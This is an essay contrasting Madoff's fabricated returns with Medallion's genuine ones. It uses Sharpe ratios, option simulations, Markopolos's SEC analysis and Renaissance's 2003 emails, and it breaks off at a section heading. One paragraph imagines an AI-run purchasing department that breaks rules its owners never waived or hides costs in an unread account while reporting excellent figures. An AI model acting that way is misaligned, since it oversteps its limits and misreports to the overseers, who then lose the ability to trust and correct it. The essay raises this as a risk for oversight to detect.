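# Exceptional performance as a warning sign: Madoff's smooth returns and Renaissance's Medallion fund

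## What did the two funds report, and what became of them?

An exceptional record is a run of reported results far better or far steadier than those of comparable people or organizations. It may come from unusual skill or from fraud, and two American investment operations of the same decades provide a clear example of each. Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker, reported gains of about 15% a year with almost no losing months, until he confessed in December 2008 that he had invented them. Renaissance Technologies, a Long Island firm that the mathematician James Simons founded in 1982, runs a fund named Medallion. Medallion's average gains before fees were real, although they were more than four times Madoff's and so seemed harder to believe on their face.

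### Madoff's method and his results

A hedge fund is a private investment pool open mainly to institutions and wealthy people. Its manager may borrow money, bet on falling prices and trade contracts that ordinary funds avoid. The manager usually takes a yearly percentage of the assets and a share of the profits, so returns before fees (gross) can be much higher than returns after fees (net).

Madoff denied that he ran a hedge fund. His firm was a market maker, which quoted prices at which it would buy and sell shares and earned the small difference between them. Most of the money he managed came through feeder funds, which collect investors' money and hand it to another manager. One feeder, Fairfield Sentry, had been sending him money since 1989. The feeders kept all the performance fees, and Madoff said he was content with commissions on the trades.

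His stated strategy, split-strike conversion, relied on options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price until a set date; a put option gives the right to sell. Madoff said that he bought 30 to 35 large stocks that moved with the S&P 100 index, sold index calls with a fixed price above the index's current level, and bought index puts with a fixed price below it. Suppose the index stands at 100, the calls have a fixed price of 105 and the puts one of 95. If the index drops to 80, the puts cover the losses below 95, so the total loss is about 5. If it climbs to 120, the gains above 105 go to the buyer of the calls, so the strategy gains about 5. The money from selling the calls pays for most of the puts. The strategy limits large losses and large gains, but it doesn't prevent small losses, which are common in an index's monthly returns.

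The trade newsletter MAR/Hedge examined Fairfield Sentry's record in May 2001, in an article that survives as Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001). The fund had reported a loss in only four of 139 months, and never one of more than 0.55%. Its investors had made a total of 397.5% between July 1989 and February 2001. With $6 billion to $7 billion, Madoff's operation would have ranked first or second by size in a database of more than 1,100 hedge funds, although few people on Wall Street knew that he managed money. Yet Fairfield Sentry's returns were middling, ranking 240th by absolute return among 423 funds with five years of results.

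A second set of figures comes from Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist at a Boston firm that had sold a similar product. His notes for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, survive among the Madoff exhibits of the SEC (2001). They list the monthly returns of an unnamed "Manager B", whom Markopolos identified as Madoff, from January 1993 to March 2000. The S&P 500, the main index of large American stocks, fell in 26 of those 87 months and Madoff in three. From 1993 to 1999 Madoff's yearly returns averaged 15.6%, while those of the index averaged 22%, so a client would have made more money by simply holding the market. (The newsletter and the notes are not independent witnesses. Markopolos told the SEC that journalists at MAR/Hedge already had his material.)

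### Medallion's results

Medallion opened in March 1988. It lost 4.1% in 1989, according to *How does this prize-winning mathematician and former code breaker...* (Lux, 2000), and Simons stopped trading for six months to rebuild the strategy around statistical models. The fund has not reported a losing year since. It holds thousands of positions for short periods and makes a small average profit on each. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades.

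Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* made Medallion's yearly figures public in 2019. From 1988 to 2018 the fund's returns averaged 66% a year before fees, and its trading gains passed $100 billion. After Renaissance's fees of 5% of assets and up to 44% of profits, returns still averaged 39% a year, as Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Zuckerman cites "Medallion Annual Reports" and investors, but only regulators and auditors have had access to the books, according to AIER, an American economic research institute. Anyone arguing that the numbers are real therefore has to use other evidence, such as tax and court records.

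The 66% is also an average of single-year returns, not the rate at which anyone's fortune grew. The finance professor Bradford Cornell compounded the yearly returns and found that $100 would have become $398.7 million over the 31 years, a rate of 63.3% a year, as CXO Advisory summarizes the calculation. No investor could have achieved this, because Renaissance paid profits out and held the fund at about $10 billion through most of the 2010s, according to Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches... Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims*. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, worked instead from the fund's size and trading profits to arrive at 32.6% a year before fees. They estimate that Simons's own wealth grew by 25.6% a year over 33 years. Both rates are still enormous for such a long period.

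### Two ways of being too good

People said both records were too good to be true, but they meant different things. The more than a dozen traders, consultants and fund managers who spoke anonymously to MAR/Hedge about Madoff did not necessarily doubt that he could earn 15% a year, but they doubted that he could do it so steadily. Madoff replied that his returns were modest, nowhere near those of the top managers, and that they looked smooth only because they were reported monthly. Within each month, he said, the volatility was "all over the place". This is a poor answer, because a fund that swings about during the month should end more of its months at a loss.

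Medallion's returns were hard to explain because they were so large. Cornell imagined an investor who knew at the start of every month whether stocks or Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) would do better, and always chose correctly. That investor's $100 would have grown to $331,288, less than a thousandth of the Medallion sum. Cornell could find no convincing explanation for the fund's performance. A hedge fund consultant who had read the paper told Whyte that Medallion should instead be compared with high-speed trading firms, because it resembles them in being a technology business that needs rather little capital. The objection is fair, but neither Cornell nor anyone else Whyte interviewed could name a quantitative fund that had done as well for as long.

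### One number for both

Finance has a standard way of putting size and steadiness into a single figure. William Sharpe, later a professor at Stanford, devised it in the 1960s to show how much return investors can expect for the ups and downs they accept, as Dugan (2005), in *Sharpe Point*, explains. The formula is:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns

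The risk-free rate is the return on a safe investment such as a Treasury bill, and the standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average. Fairfield Sentry's investors earned about 15% a year with a standard deviation of 3.0%, and Treasury bills paid roughly 5% in that period. This gives a ratio of (15 − 5) ÷ 3.0, or about 3.3. MAR/Hedge printed 3.4, the highest ratio among the 41 funds in the database with results for the same years. By comparison, Lux gives three-year ratios of 0.42 and 0.64 for two leading American mutual fund managers of the late 1990s.

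Published ratios for Medallion vary, and so do the ways they were calculated. Lux does not say whether the figures in the profile are based on monthly or yearly returns. Market Folly's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion Fund* (2010) quotes a ratio for yearly returns from a book by Rachel and William Ziemba. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) fits a mathematical model of bet sizes to the logarithms of Zuckerman's yearly returns, apparently without subtracting the risk-free rate, an omission that raises the result. A ratio can be calculated directly from Cornell's averages and standard deviations, using a risk-free rate of 3% for the longer period.

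| Record | Period | Returns used | Sharpe ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff (Fairfield Sentry) | July 1989 to February 2001 | net, apparently monthly | 3.4 | Institutional Investor |
| Madoff ("Manager B") | 1993 to 1999 | net, yearly | about 8 | calculated from SEC |
| Medallion | 1990s | interval not stated | 1.89 | Lux |
| Medallion | 1995 to 1999 | interval not stated | 2.52 | Lux |
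| Medallion | January 1993 to April 2005 | net, yearly | 1.68 | Market Folly |
| Medallion | 1988 to 2018 | gross, yearly | about 2.0 | calculated from CXO Advisory |
| Medallion | 1988 to 2018 | net, yearly | about 1.8 | calculated from CXO Advisory |
| Medallion | 1988 to 2018 | gross, yearly logarithms, model | 2.72 | *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* |

Madoff comes out ahead in every row, but the rows do not compare like with like. His ratio rises from 3.4 with monthly returns to about 8 with yearly returns, because his few weaker months don't show up in the yearly figures, which were all between 13% and 17%. Yearly returns lower Medallion's ratio, because the formula counts the difference between a 40% gain one year and a 100% gain the next as risk, even though nobody lost money. Gergaud and Ziemba (2012) make this criticism in *Great Investors*, where Medallion gets only a modest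 rating from the ordinary Sharpe ratio but a high one from a modified version that counts only losses.

The period matters as much. Bloomberg Businessweek found that Medallion lost money in 24 of the 120 months of its first full decade, or one in five, against about one in 35 for Fairfield Sentry. In the next decade Medallion had three losing months, all with losses smaller than 1%. The change fits Zuckerman's account of a new stock-trading system that Mercer and Peter Brown, both formerly of IBM, built. *Postscript* (Ziemba and Ziemba, 2011), whose data cover months before and after the change, counts 17 losing months in 148. In the 1990s, then, Madoff's returns were much smoother than Medallion's. On monthly returns from the 2000s, Medallion may well have matched or beaten the ratio that MAR/Hedge found so striking, but the published figures don't settle this. Someone who took a Sharpe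 ratio above 3 as proof of fraud would have been right about Madoff but quite possibly wrong about Medallion a few years later.

### What became of them

Madoff's operation was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and reports it as profit. It lasts only while new deposits cover withdrawals. During the 2008 financial crisis, clients asked to withdraw more than Madoff had. He told his sons in December that the business was a lie, and federal agents arrested him on December 11. He pleaded guilty in March 2009, a judge sentenced him to 150 years in June, and he died in prison in 2021.

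Simons withdrew from Medallion's daily management around 2010 and has since died. Duprey, in *The Greatest Fund Ever?*, describes the fund as still running in 2026 under Brown. Duprey also writes that it never had a losing year, which overlooks the 1989 loss. Medallion gained 76% in 2018. Of Dollars and Data, an investment blog, extends the series to 2021 and gives compound returns of 62% a year before fees and 37% after. More recent reports cover the funds Renaissance offers to outsiders. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, from November 2026, reports one of them up 12.3% for the year and another up 22.4%. These funds use different strategies, so their results don't show how Medallion performed.

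### Three explanations

Markopolos opened his 2001 notes for the SEC by promising to prove one of three things about Madoff in 25 minutes or less. The first was that the returns were genuine because Madoff's people were "incredibly talented and/or lucky", in which case Markopolos was wasting the SEC's time. The second was that the returns were real but came from a process other than the advertised one. The third was that the fund was a Ponzi scheme. The same three possibilities apply to any exceptional record.

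In 2001, the second possibility attracted most of the suspicion. Some people who spoke to MAR/Hedge guessed that Madoff was topping up the funds with profits from his market making, perhaps to use the investors' money as cheap capital. Markopolos thought he might be trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders, which would have produced real money at those customers' expense. Markopolos's calculations had persuaded him that the stated strategy could not yield the stated returns, but he conceded that he had no hard evidence of fraud. If he was right about the strategy, the first explanation was false as Madoff told it, but either of the other two could still be true.

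Secrecy alone does not put a fund in the second group. Renaissance keeps its models secret from nearly everyone, but its investors know this. Markopolos had in mind a manager who advertises one source of profit but makes money from another. The distinction matters because each explanation calls for a different response. A genuine record should be left alone or copied. Hidden means call for an inquiry into who is paying for the profit, and a fabricated record calls for securing whatever money is left.

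The same question arises for an AI-run organization, meaning a firm, agency or unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions. The worry is that it will drift, meaning that it will move away from what the people responsible for it want, whether or not its reported results suffer. An AI-run purchasing department might report costs a third below those of any department run by people. It may have found better suppliers, broken rules that its owners would never knowingly have waived, or moved the costs to an account that nobody reads. The owners would see the same low figure in all three cases, and because they expected the AI systems to outdo people, they would have less reason to find it odd than Madoff's skeptics had.

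## Could Madoff's stated strategy have produced his returns?

An outsider can test an organization's exceptional record without seeing its books if the organization has explained how it gets its results. The marketing documents for Madoff's clients described his split-strike conversion strategy in enough detail for an options specialist to estimate what it should earn. Markopolos made such an estimate in 2000. After the collapse, Bernard and Boyle (2009) simulated the strategy with almost 18 years of market prices in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*. Both analyses showed that Madoff's results did not fit the strategy.

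### One month of the strategy

This example uses an index at 100, a put with a fixed price (a strike) of 95 and a call with a strike of 105, both lasting one month. It assumes that interest rates are 4% a year and that traders expect the index to have a volatility, or yearly standard deviation, of about 19%. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard way to value options, values the call at 0.66 and the put at 0.46. The manager sells the call, buys the put and keeps the difference of 0.20. Dividends would add less than 0.1 a month, so the table omits them.

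| Index after one month | Gain or loss on the shares | Put pays | Call costs | Kept from the options' prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | +10 | 0 | −5 | +0.20 | +5.20 |
| 103 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 | +3.20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 97 | −3 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 | −2.80 |
| 90 | −10 | +5 | 0 | +0.20 | −4.80 |

The options cap gains and losses at about 5%, but in most months the index ends between the two strikes, where the options have almost no effect and the client gains or loses roughly what the index does. In the monthly returns that Markopolos gave the SEC, the S&P 500 moved by less than 5% in 68 of the 87 months. It fell by more than 5% in only three, so the put would rarely have paid anything. At the prices above, the strategy would have lost money in 25 of the 26 months when the index fell, but Madoff reported gains in 23 of them.

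A more cautious manager could buy a put with a strike closer to the index. Fairfield Sentry's worst month before 2001 was a loss of 0.55%, so suppose the strike is 99.5. The put then costs about 1.82, four times as much as before. To pay for it, the manager has to sell a call with a strike of about 101.2, which limits the client's gain to about 1.2% a month. Bernard and Boyle found that Fairfield Sentry gained an average of 0.84% a month over the whole period they studied. If the index falls in three months out of ten, as it did in Markopolos's figures, the strategy could average that much only by making the maximum gain in every rising month and losing nothing in any falling one.

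### Markopolos's deduction

Markopolos worked at Rampart Investment Management in Boston. He recalls in his written statement to Congress, *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), that a colleague, Frank Casey, heard about Madoff from investors in New York and asked him to copy the strategy so that Rampart could compete. Markopolos worked from a one-page marketing document that described the method and listed the monthly returns. He gave the SEC's Boston office an eight-page analysis in May 2000 and sent a longer version in October 2001.

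Markopolos considered each possible source of the returns in turn. A split-strike conversion holds shares, so its returns should rise and fall with the market. But the marketing document reported a correlation of only 0.06 with the S&P 500, so he concluded that the returns did not come from the market. He doubted that they came from the options either, partly because too few index options existed to protect a fund of that size. The remaining source was dividends, which the document called an "integral part of the strategy". The S&P 100 was then yielding 0.94% a year, while Madoff was reporting returns of more than 15%.

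Markopolos treated the figure of 0.06 as a correlation and seems never to have noticed that it was probably a beta. Correlation measures how consistently two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Beta measures how far one typically moves when the other moves by 1%. A fund that always rises and falls with the market, but by much less, has a high correlation and a low beta. Bernard and Boyle give Fairfield Sentry's beta as 0.06 and its correlation with the index as 0.3. *The rat without tail*, an actuarial article on the case, also describes the 6% as a beta. The monthly returns in Markopolos's own notes give a beta of about 0.09 and a correlation of about 0.4.

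The mistake matters because Markopolos told Congress that he had expected a correlation of about 50% and would not have questioned anything from 30% to 60%. The correct correlation was therefore acceptable by his own standard. The number he called a correlation was the fund's beta, and he was right to find it absurd, because the strategy in the table moves one for one with the index in an ordinary month, while Madoff's fund moved less than a tenth as much.

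Markopolos's count of losing months doesn't have that problem. In August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, the S&P 500 fell 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. In January 2000 the index fell 5.09% and Madoff reported a gain of 2.72%. Markopolos also pointed out that a basket of 30 to 35 stocks carries a risk that index options don't cover. If one of 33 equal holdings goes bankrupt, the portfolio loses about 3% even if the index doesn't move that month. Madoff apparently had no such loss in seven years.

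Markopolos also had direct experience of a similar product, Rampart's Protected Equity Program, which earned about two-thirds of the market's return with one-third of its risk and lost money in falling months. In his notes for the SEC, he called it astounding that Madoff claimed 80% of the market's return with the same third of the risk. Both of his figures for Madoff are wrong. The 80% comes from an index return without dividends. With dividends included, Madoff earned about 71% of the market's return, hardly more than Rampart's share. The risk figure is too high, which makes Madoff's record look less unusual than it was. The notes give his yearly standard deviation as 4.3%, but the monthly figure beside it, 0.83%, works out at 2.9% a year, less than a quarter of the market's. Madoff's return was therefore close to what an honest version of the strategy had earned, but he seemed to take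 unusually little risk.

For an outside comparison Markopolos used Gateway, a publicly traded mutual fund with a similar stated method.

| Year | S&P 500 with dividends | Gateway | Madoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 10.06% | 7.40% | 14.55% |
| 1994 | 1.33% | 5.57% | 13.12% |
| 1995 | 37.62% | 11.04% | 16.68% |
| 1996 | 22.96% | 10.83% | 15.96% |
| 1997 | 33.38% | 12.04% | 16.52% |
| 1998 | 28.58% | 12.26% | 15.83% |
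| 1999 | 21.04% | 12.97% | 16.69% |

Madoff beat Gateway every year, by more than five percentage points on average. But the table is weaker evidence than the monthly returns. It compares him with only one fund, and a better manager might beat one competitor for seven years. Gateway also had no losing year and fairly even results, so the yearly figures don't show how unusually smooth Madoff's returns were.

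Market timing was one possible explanation that avoided these objections. An investor told Markopolos that Madoff had sold everything and held cash in July 1998 and again in December 1999, just before the market fell. A manager who could do that reliably would have few losing months and a low beta. The story fits August 1998, when Madoff's gain of 0.30% was about what cash might earn. It fits January 2000 badly, because Treasury bills were paying 5.8% a year, or just under 0.5% a month, and Madoff reported 2.72%. He would also have had to buy back in at a good moment during a falling month. Markopolos gave the story little weight because Madoff's own brokerage produced the trade tickets that supported it.

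### Front-running or a Ponzi scheme

Markopolos thought that if the returns did not come from the strategy, Madoff was either running a Ponzi scheme or front-running, which means trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. Front-running was plausible because the brokerage handled many orders. A broker who knows that a customer wants to buy at $50 can buy at slightly above $50 himself. If the price rises, he profits, and if it falls, he can sell to the customer at a small loss.

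That knowledge works like a free option, so Markopolos valued it with the Black-Scholes formula. In the notes in the SEC exhibits, its value for an average share price of $46 is 3 cents a share if the advantage lasts one minute and 12 cents if it lasts 15 minutes. Markopolos later testified that, given what he then believed about the fund's size, front-running could have produced returns of 30% to 60% a year. That would have been more than enough to cover the returns Madoff reported.

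The notes also contain arguments against the order-flow explanation. Knowing who wants to buy IBM shares in the next few minutes does not reveal where the price will be next month. Investors who mentioned the order flow were thinking partly of electronic trading networks, which became important only around 1998, yet the returns had been just as good in 1993. Some investors had heard that Madoff made far more than 15% and paid them 15.5% for the use of their money. Markopolos asked why anyone with such a safe business would borrow at that rate when banks would lend for much less.

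Markopolos changed his mind during a sales trip to Europe in 2002. He met 14 French and Swiss private banks and fund managers, and all of them boasted that Madoff was closed to new investors but would still take their money. Markopolos reasoned that a front-runner would not want new money, because order flow yields only so much profit. More money would dilute the returns, and customers would notice larger trades more easily. A Ponzi scheme needs new deposits to survive. The hearing record of the House Committee on Financial Services, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), gives his team's estimates of the fund's size as $3 billion to $7 billion in 2000, $12 billion to $20 billion in 2001 and $30 billion in 2005. He also did not believe that brokerage customers would have overlooked front-running at the largest of those sizes.

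Markopolos's November 2005 submission therefore ranked the explanations. It listed 29 red flags and, in a passage that Skinner (2008) quotes, called Madoff Securities "the world's largest Ponzi Scheme". Many of the flags were not about returns. Institutional Investor's *The Number 29* mentions that there was no independent auditor and that only family members had access to the books. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* treats the missing fees as stronger evidence than the mathematics, since a prominent broker had little reason to run a giant fund in near secrecy without charging a management fee. In his covering email, Markopolos still allowed a "slight chance" that the returns were real and came from front-running.

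That ranking went against Markopolos's own interest. The SEC could pay rewards only for insider trading, which he hoped would include front-running, and his submission pointed out that a Ponzi scheme would earn him nothing. Yet Peter Lamore, an SEC examiner who had recently inspected Madoff's firm, told colleagues in an exchange (Lamore 2005) that Markopolos wanted to make money, and that after reading the analysis he felt "much better that he is incorrect". His colleague John Nee agreed that neither a Ponzi scheme nor front-running seemed likely, although there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does".

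According to staff testimony among the SEC exhibits, the earlier examination focused on front-running. The examiners found none and treated its absence as a point in Madoff's favor. It should have made them more worried, because if the stated strategy could not produce the returns and front-running was not producing them, a Ponzi scheme became more likely.

### What the strategy would have earned

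Markopolos argued from experience and a few comparisons. Bernard and Boyle calculated what the strategy would have returned in each of the 215 months from December 1990 to October 2008. Their simulated investor holds the S&P 500, buys a one-month put 5% below the index and sells a one-month call 5% above it. When the options expire, the investor settles them, reinvests all the money in the index and repeats the trade. The simulation includes dividends but no trading costs. It prices the options with the Black-Scholes formula, using the VIX, an index of the volatility that option traders expect. The VIX averaged 19.24% over the period.

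Over the same months Fairfield Sentry reported an average return of 10.59% a year with a volatility of 2.45% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.47. (The return is lower than in the 1990s because Madoff reported single-digit gains after 2000.) The simulated strategy returned 11.68% a year, more than Madoff claimed, but its volatility was 10.72%, over four times as high, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.657. On these figures, Madoff's method could plausibly have produced his average return, but not with such low volatility.

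The 11.68% is too generous. Bernard and Boyle had reason to suspect it because the simulated strategy's Sharpe ratio was almost twice that of the index, which options could not achieve according to their own theory. They traced the problem to the simulation's option prices, which assumed the same expected volatility for puts and calls. In real markets, puts below the index are relatively expensive and calls above it relatively cheap, a pattern traders call the volatility skew. A common explanation is that investors pay extra for protection against a crash. Market prices implied an average volatility of 20.34% for the puts the strategy buys and 14.92% for the calls it sells.

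In the example with the index at 100, using those two volatilities raises the put's price from 0.46 to 0.54 and lowers the call's from 0.66 to 0.33, so the manager pays 0.21 each month instead of keeping 0.20. The difference of 0.41 a month comes to about five percentage points a year, the same loss Bernard and Boyle found when they put realistic prices into their simulation. The strategy's return falls to between 6% and 7%, well below what Madoff reported.

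The simulation contradicts Markopolos's account as well as Madoff's. Markopolos told Congress that the described strategy would have struggled to earn more than 0% after fees and expenses. In the simulation, it earned about two percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, before costs, which made it mediocre but not worthless.

The simulation made some choices that Madoff might have made differently, such as setting strikes exactly 5% from the index. Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang tried other strikes in *Risk Management Lessons from Madoff Fraud*. Bernard and Boyle report that they could reproduce the low volatility by buying puts with strikes almost level with the index, but this also lowered the return. The risk-analysis company Riskdata also simulated several versions, using only what ordinary investors knew. Euromoney's *Risk management madoff returns made up* quotes its conclusion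 that the only way to match the performance was to invest with Madoff. However, Riskdata's *The Madoff Case* (2009) concedes that the published description of the strategy was too incomplete to replicate fully.

### A ceiling on the Sharpe ratio

Bernard and Boyle also looked for an upper bound, the best result that any choice of strikes could give. In the Black-Scholes model an investor can reproduce every option by trading the index and safe bonds in changing amounts. Options therefore rearrange the risks and rewards of the index without adding a new source of profit, and this limits the Sharpe ratio. Over a period of T years the limit is:

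Maximum Sharpe ratio = √(e^(((μ − r) ÷ σ)² × T) − 1)

Here μ is the expected yearly return on the index, r the risk-free rate and σ the volatility of the index. Bernard and Boyle use 10%, 4% and 20%, which gives a maximum Sharpe ratio of 0.3069 over one year. Holding the index gives about 0.29, so even perfectly chosen options add little. With strikes equally far from the index, the ratio never falls below 0.2432 and the correlation with the index never falls below 0.732.

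Fairfield Sentry's Sharpe ratio was 2.47. With a volatility of 20%, the formula allows a ratio that high only if stocks beat Treasury bills by at least 28 percentage points every year. No plausible change to the inputs would be enough to produce Fairfield Sentry's ratio.

Bernard and Boyle conclude that the claimed returns were "theoretically impossible". This is true for someone who holds the index and trades options on it in a market that behaves as the model assumes. It does not apply to a manager who picks stocks that outperform the index, knows when to leave the market or sees customers' orders in advance, because the model does not include those sources of profit.

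### What the argument rules out

The calculations show that Madoff's account of his method was false or badly incomplete, but not that the money was missing. Markopolos was careful about this difference in 2001, when he wrote in his notes for the SEC that if Madoff was generating such returns, "and he may well be", he was not doing it with index options. By 2009 Markopolos remembered having proved within four hours that Madoff was a fraud. He reached that conclusion by counting both of his explanations as fraud, since front-running is illegal too. The calculations did not rule out other explanations, such as Madoff topping up clients' returns with honest profits from the brokerage.

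Many investors seem to have believed that Madoff's profits were real but came from a hidden source. Hedgeye's *If the Shoe Fits…* claims that many managers who sent him money apparently thought he was front-running his own brokerage's orders. The claim is secondhand, but it matches what investors were telling Markopolos in 2000, when he noted that every Ponzi scheme needs a story about where its great returns come from. Madoff's order flow made a good story because it turned his implausible record into a reason to invest. Clients who noticed that his stated strategy could not work could attribute the profits to front-running instead.

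Stock picking was a more respectable explanation. Madoff chose which 30 to 35 stocks to hold, and a good enough selection could make up for a mediocre options strategy. Bernard and Boyle report that Clauss and colleagues produced returns like Madoff's by adding 8.5 percentage points a year for stock picking to a simulated split-strike strategy. That calculation ignored the volatility skew, and with realistic option prices Madoff would have needed much more skill.

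Bernard and Boyle reply that a manager who could beat the market by 8.5 points a year would not need to buy so much protection. But a gifted stock picker might still want to remove the market's ups and downs, because clients value steadiness and will accept a lower return to get it. The steadiness of the returns is harder to explain. Even if all of Fairfield Sentry's 2.45% volatility came from the stock selection, the extra return would be about three and a half times its own standard deviation, year after year. The selected stocks also had to follow the S&P 100 closely for the index options to protect them, which would leave little room to beat the index by 8.5 points. Stocks that beat it by that much would normally diverge from it in some months and cause losses that the put does not cover.

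Markopolos had another reason for suspecting fraud that did not depend on options. He told the SEC that whenever he had thought a company's or manager's numbers were too good to be true, "there has been fraud involved". He did not say how many cases he had in mind or how he had checked them. Frauds that collapse become news, but he might never have learned that a record he suspected was honest. He could therefore have remembered being right every time even if some of his suspicions had been wrong.

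## Did Madoff's trades exist, and who could have checked?

Even a strategy capable of Madoff's returns would have needed shares and options to trade, and someone on the other side of each trade. Outsiders could therefore check his claims without knowing what the strategy should earn, by comparing the size of his supposed positions with the size of the market. Regulators could also ask the institutions that settle trades whether he had made any.

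### Were there enough options?

Markopolos made the comparison with the market for a single day, in the notes that survive as the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). He used open interest, the number of option contracts outstanding when a day's trading ends. On May 2, 2000, the Chicago Board Options Exchange had open interest of 102,745 calls on the S&P 100. Each contract covers 100 times the index, which closed at 776.75, so all the calls together covered shares worth:

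102,745 × 100 × $776.75 = about $7.98 billion

The 122,731 outstanding puts covered about $9.53 billion. Markopolos worked from a one-page document in which an outside fund described its manager. According to that document, the calls sold and the puts bought each matched the value of the shares, so every billion dollars in the strategy needed a billion dollars' worth of calls and another billion dollars' worth of puts. Outsiders did not know how much Madoff managed, and the figures in Markopolos's papers ranged from $3 billion to over $12 billion.

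| Money in the strategy | Calls needed | Share of all outstanding calls | Share of all outstanding puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |
| $10 billion | 128,700 | 125% | 105% |
| $12 billion | 154,500 | 150% | 126% |

If Madoff had $10 billion or more to hedge, the exchange did not have enough contracts. With $7 billion, he would have needed almost nine in ten of all call options. With $3 billion, his share alone would not prove much, so Markopolos also argued that other traders would be bound to notice a firm with a third of the open interest and would move prices against it until it was "squashed like a bug". These percentages understate Madoff's share of the contracts he could use, because open interest covers every strike and expiry date and he needed only a few of them.

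The calculation has two gaps. It covers one day, and investors had heard that Madoff sometimes moved entirely into cash. If he was in cash on May 2, he needed no options. The exchange's figures also leave out over-the-counter options, which dealers sell privately. Only the dealers could say whether Madoff was buying those, and in 2003 Renaissance asked them.

### How Renaissance judged Madoff

Renaissance was indirectly invested with Madoff through Meritage, a fund that invested with other managers. Nat Simons, the son of Renaissance's founder, was Meritage's portfolio manager, according to Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004*. Renaissance had a total return swap, a contract under which another firm paid it whatever a set of investments earned, and one of those investments was a Madoff account.

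The staff's e-mails about the stake date from November 13 to 21, 2003, and survive among the exhibits of the SEC (2003) with the names blacked out. The finance professor Varma, in *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies*, considers them the best leads the SEC ever got, because the writers never meant a regulator to read them. They are also better evidence than recollections from after the collapse, when anyone who had avoided Madoff had reason to remember being suspicious.

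Simons started with gossip. A former Madoff trader applying for a job had said that Madoff "cherry-picks trades", meaning he gave the profitable ones to a favored account. A hedge fund consultant expected Madoff to have a serious problem within a year. Simons did not understand how Madoff made money, or why he let his clients keep so much of it. He also mistakenly believed that the auditor was Madoff's brother-in-law.

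On the other side, the investment had returned an average of 12.16% a year over three years and had the best risk-adjusted record in the portfolio. But if it became worthless, the loss would erase 80% of that year's profits. Simons proposed selling unless the group could quickly become comfortable with the risk that a regulator would step in. In his e-mail, he mentioned allegations and frozen accounts, but not a Ponzi scheme.

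A week later the firm's risk manager tried to estimate how much money the strategy could handle. Markopolos had counted the contracts outstanding, but the risk manager counted the contracts traded each day, which is a tighter limit because nobody can buy more contracts than are traded. The risk manager took the volume in S&P 100 options around the dates on Madoff's statements and assumed that half of it was at the strike Madoff used, which the e-mail calls generous. If Madoff had made every one of those trades, he could have hedged about $750 million of shares. The e-mail gives $2.1 billion for trades spread over three days, although three times $750 million is $2.25 billion.

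The staff had heard estimates of the size of Madoff's fund ranging from $5 billion to $15 billion. At $750 million a day, he would have needed seven trading days to hedge $5 billion. Hedging $15 billion would have taken 20 trading days, by which time a one-month option has almost expired.

Over-the-counter trading didn't explain Madoff's reported trades either. Renaissance had spoken to several dealers, and none of them saw significant volume in S&P 100 options. Madoff had also said he needed to spread his trades over several days, which made little sense if he was dealing privately.

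The call in each reported trade had the strike nearest to the index's closing level, which nobody knows until the market closes. Option volume rose three- or fourfold on the days when Madoff supposedly traded. This seemed to support him, though the risk manager thought that so much activity should have worsened his prices. Both patterns are easy to explain if someone wrote up the trades afterward, using old price and volume records to pick busy days and convenient strikes.

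In another e-mail, from November 14, the risk manager asked who was "taking the hit on the other side" of Madoff's trades. The client accounts consistently bought and sold shares at better prices than the close. A dealer might agree to sell Madoff options if he also supplied the shares to hedge them, but the dealer would have lost money on the shares every time. Madoff would have needed a partner willing to do this with $10 billion to $15 billion. The risk manager added that someone had to cover the risk "if he is doing these trades at all", and concluded that none of it seemed to add up.

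Renaissance was unusually well placed to judge the share prices because it made enormous numbers of trades itself. Its staff ruled out any legitimate method they knew of, and Varma quotes their later explanation: "Well, I knew it wasn't possible because of what we do." This was strong evidence, although a firm that reasons this way would also dismiss a competitor who had honestly found something better.

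Renaissance still kept half of its stake. Varma reports that some staff wanted to sell everything, while others were reassured that Madoff had come through an SEC investigation. Halving the stake meant that a total loss would cost about 40% of a year's profits instead of 80%. Newsday reports that the firm later sold the rest.

The writer Malcolm Gladwell uses the decision as an example of people's bias toward believing others, according to LitCharts' *Nat Simons Character Analysis*. It may also have been a bet, since much of what the staff suspected was improper trading that earned real money, and an investor who believed that might stay for a while. But Treasury bills were paying about 1%, so an investor expecting 12.16% from Madoff would earn less on average than from Treasury bills once the chance of losing everything within a year passed about 10%. After the risk manager's e-mail, it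 would have been reasonable to put the chance higher than that.

The SEC learned of the e-mails in April 2004, when its examiner Thomas Thanasules was inspecting Renaissance on other matters. According to his messages, which Eschwie (2004) passed on in *E-mails obtained during IA examination*, the firm told him that the e-mails' writers had heard some "chatter" at a conference and "just overreacted". It also said that it still had money in the investment and was reducing the position because of its rate of return and its size in the portfolio. Some of the staff had wanted to stay invested because the SEC had cleared Madoff. The firm's remaining stake then made the staff's warnings look less serious to the SEC.

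Thanasules passed the e-mails to his manager anyway. He agreed in testimony to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that the writers were credible and that what they wrote raised a red flag about whether Madoff was trading at all. Nobody asked him any questions about Madoff afterward, and he could not recall anyone asking for more documents.

### The records that a trade creates

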